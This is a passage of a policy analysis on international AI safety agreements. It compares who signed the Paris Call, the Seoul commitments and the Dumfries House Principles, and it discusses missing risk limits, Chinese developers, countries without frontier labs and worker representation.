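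The number of governments that signed is still unclear. According to Technomedia, the Élysée's list had grown to twelve states (including Kenya) by 10 November, plus ten companies and seven civil society organisations. Technomedia also reported that Britain and Japan had attended without signing, but the Dutch government named both as signatories that same day. None of the accounts lists the United States, China, Google or Meta as signatories, and Technomedia notes that xAI was also missing.

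Google, Meta and xAI had all signed in Seoul, so joining one arrangement does not guarantee that a company will join the next. Google's absence matters less than Meta's, because Google has signed the whole EU code of practice and Meta has signed neither text.

A company's international commitments are also less reliable without its home government's support. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in Paris to support outside evaluators, but only weeks earlier both had withheld models from British testers because the White House wanted to test them first. A company can make commitments that its government declines to make, but it is likely to break them if the government objects.

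### The missing risk limits

The French safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacks a means of enforcement, and Stanciuc's report notes the absence of shared risk limits, which CeSIA had argued for before the signing. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* objects that a pressure cooker or a bag of cement needs outside certification before it can be sold in Europe, while AI developers assess themselves against levels of "acceptable risk" that they have chosen.

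The companies' own limits can diverge widely. According to CeSIA's fundraising page on Manifund, OpenAI's threshold for a model that accelerates AI progress is a fivefold acceleration, while Anthropic's is twofold. A model that tripled the pace would therefore cross only Anthropic's threshold. The Paris text would not require OpenAI to treat that model as Anthropic would, or to explain the difference.

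Defenders of the Paris Call could reply that a common limit first needs a common measure. Two companies may both promise to stop at a twofold acceleration and still disagree about whether a model has reached it, because one counts lines of code and the other counts successful experiments. The common testing framework could settle such disagreements. This is a fair argument for working in stages, but governments had already promised in Seoul, two and a half years earlier, to work on shared thresholds, and in Paris they agreed to work on tests but not on limits.

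### Chinese companies

China's government signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but the testing statement from the same summit did not name it. China also did not join the 27 countries that promised shared thresholds in Seoul. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed the Seoul commitments and so accepted promises about severe risks that its government had not made. This looked like good evidence for including companies. MiniMax and 01.ai also signed in February 2025.

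These signatures have so far added little that outsiders can check. None of the three companies had published a safety framework when METR last counted, in December 2025. This does not show that they are careless. Chinese rules require developers to assess many public-facing AI services and register them with the authorities, though much of that process concerns political and other prohibited content. The companies may see no benefit in writing another document for a foreign audience, especially when there are no consequences for not doing so.

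The leaders of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, have been more willing than most to sign statements in their own names. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) records that Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the call to prohibit developing superintelligence. The institute found a few current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories, but none of those companies' leaders and no one from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* includes Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang. A personal signature does not commit a company to anything, but these two are evidence against the assumption that Chinese developers will not discuss extreme risks with foreigners.

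The larger gap is among the developers of China's leading open-weight models. DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) appear on neither the Seoul list nor any published Paris list. However, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among seventeen Chinese companies that made safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance in December 2024. Those commitments covered matters such as adversarial testing and transparency.

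Even if DeepSeek signed the Paris Call, the shutdown promise, which is the most concrete one in the text, would do little about models that are already public. It does not cover copies that other people have downloaded. For open-weight models, the most important decision is whether to release the weights at all, and the Paris Call does not limit that.

China's government is probably not beyond reach either. In February 2025 it was among the 58 countries that signed the declaration at the Paris AI Action Summit, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain notably refused to sign. China later led the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its government seems ready to join arrangements between states, particularly those it helps to shape, so it is a poorer example of a government that others must work around than the United States, at least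 since 2025.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The Ditchley Foundation published the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, less than a month after the Paris signing. They resulted from King Charles III's meeting with AI leaders that September and confidential discussions afterwards. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the principles call on developers to address the unintended consequences of AI, including potential existential risks.

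Press accounts differ on whether any companies signed the Dumfries House principles. Some describe Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as signatories, but an Associated Press report carried by ABC News says only that company representatives were "on hand". The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists no signatories. It says people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies contributed to developing the principles. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, "welcomed" them. The foundation organised the drafting and had good reason to publicise any signatures, so the companies are best described as contributors.

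That makes the principles a weaker source of obligations than the Seoul or Paris texts. A contributor has not promised to do anything, and the foundation states that it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles could still be useful as a standard that employees or journalists cite against a company that helped write them. Google, which had stayed out of the Paris Call, also took part, perhaps because contributing committed it to so much less.

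### Who took part in the main arrangements

| Arrangement | States | Companies | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | Ten countries and the EU | Ten | China |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | None; Britain and South Korea were hosts | Sixteen, later twenty, of which three are Chinese | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI |
| Paris AI Action Summit declaration, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China and India | None | United States, Britain |
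| EU code of practice, July 2025 | None; EU law stands behind it | 21 in full by September 2026; xAI for one chapter | Meta |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 at the signing, 38 by November | None | United States |
| White House accord, September 2026 | United States | Six, all American | Microsoft, Amazon |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six, nine or twelve, depending on the list | Nine or ten | United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI |
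| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No signatories listed | Contributors only | Not applicable |

No arrangement in the table includes all of the American government, the Chinese government and the leading developers of both countries. The Seoul commitments came closest to including the developers. Companies have filled some of the gaps that governments left, most obviously in Paris, but companies' own absences have created others.

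### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier AI company, and their governments have to rely on companies based elsewhere. Adding a company to a declaration does not remove any country from it, but it indirectly disadvantages these countries because companies gain access to the leaders who make the decisions and a chance to influence the wording.

France has been especially generous with that access. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, it invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral to a working lunch with the leaders, a step that Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls unprecedented. The heads of three AI companies then briefed the United Nations Security Council in September, as *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »* reports. The private lunches, where nobody from a poorer country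 or a campaign group may be present, look harder to justify than the Council briefing. Most of the world's governments have no vote on the 15-member Council, but a briefing carries no vote, and CeSIA has also presented to the Council, according to the group's fundraising page.

The Paris Call included some countries far from the frontier. Sierra Leone is on the Dutch list, Kenya is on the Élysée list as Technomedia reported it, and Bahrain is on both the Canadian and Dutch lists. The text offers them public test results but no right to test a model themselves, though the signatories hope that existing networks will make evaluation methods more accessible across regions. Sierra Leone would depend on results that a company or a richer government chose to publish, which might not cover the languages its people speak or the ways they use AI.

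Kenya has also dealt directly with a developer, signing a joint declaration with Anthropic in September 2026 on responsible AI, research and applications (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). Days earlier, Anthropic had named Kenya in a report on threats. A country that might wait years for a hearing in an international body can get a company's attention quickly through a direct agreement. But it negotiates alone with a company that has many other customers, and it can offer much less in return than the United States or the European Union can. A company would find it harder to put off a group of African governments making the same request.

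### Workers and the public

The Paris Call mentions workers mainly as possible whistleblowers. Governments promise confidential channels for developers' employees and others, and developers recognise the importance of reporting lines that protect their researchers. People whose jobs AI may change or replace get no comparable attention. Of the four civil society organisations on the Canadian list, LawZero, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect work on AI safety, and Ifri is a foreign policy institute, so none represents workers or consumers. The unions had made much the same complaint in their open letter before Bletchley Park.

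The International Labour Organization is a precedent for including workers, who have as many votes there as employers. The Paris Call has nine or ten companies, but no union appears on the lists that the Canadian and Dutch governments published.

People left out of these arrangements have tried other ways to be heard. The campaign group Pause IA called a march through Paris for 14 November, five days after the signing of the Paris Call, to demand an international treaty halting the AI race. The route ran from the American embassy to the Chinese one (Boero 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*). The organisers evidently thought that these two governments, which had not signed the Call, mattered more than the companies that had.

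On 4 December, the day of the reception at Buckingham Palace, a French collective called IA Réveillons-nous held a press conference in a Paris theatre. Its founder, the musician Laura Operti, said she had been hired to play some pieces and refused when she found out that AI had generated them. La Brèche (2026) reports that the collective wants a citizens' convention on AI and has petitioned the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, a French advisory assembly. France has held such conventions on climate and on the end of life. In these conventions, randomly selected residents hear from experts over several weekends and make recommendations, which the government can ignore.

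A citizens' convention could give useful advice on how much risk people are willing to accept, and for what benefits, though it would not be well suited to deciding how to test a model for biological risks. Companies currently make that judgment about acceptable risk when they set their own thresholds but, unlike elected governments, they cannot claim to make it for voters. It is hard to see how including more companies would help.

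### Whether wider participation means weaker texts

The usual reply to these complaints is that larger groups agree on less, and the summits give this some support. Delegations from more than 80 countries went to New Delhi in February 2026 and produced a declaration arranged in seven "chakras", or pillars, which CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* dismisses in its title as containing no constraints. Britain refused to sign the 58-country declaration of February 2025 partly because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance", according to a spokesperson quoted in Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*. The sixteen companies in Seoul, by contrast, promised to set thresholds and to stop if they could not stay below them.

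Simple arithmetic suggests why this happens when everyone has to agree. Suppose each participant has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a particular strict clause, independently of the others. With *n* participants, the chance that all of them accept it is

0.95ⁿ.

This is about 44 per cent for 16 participants, about 5 per cent for 58, and less than 2 per cent for 80. The figures are invented. Real governments also do not decide independently, because they follow allies and trade one clause for another. That should make wide agreement easier than the formula implies, though it could make it harder if one powerful objector brings a whole bloc with it.

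But the number of parties only partly explains how strict an agreement is. The Dumfries House discussions were small compared with New Delhi but still produced general principles. The White House accord had only six companies and no enforcement. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention is strict and includes nearly every state, though it took well over a decade to negotiate. An agreement seems to be about as strict as its least willing necessary signatory will allow, so a small group helps only if it leaves that signatory out. In AI, that signatory may well be a frontier developer or its home government, and excluding either would defeat the agreement's purpose.

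A smaller group could draft the technical duties and let others join later, as the Paris signatories have done by keeping their declaration open to new endorsements. This is quicker, but the countries that join later would have no part in writing the original text. They could reasonably ask for something in exchange, such as access to unpublished test results or a part in the next revision.

Britain plans to try a group of intermediate size, the G20. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wants to use the country's G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI, which world leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, as well as countries without a frontier AI company, such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. If Burnham succeeds, the two governments missing from the Paris Call would sign the same text,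 and companies would not have to stand in for either of them.
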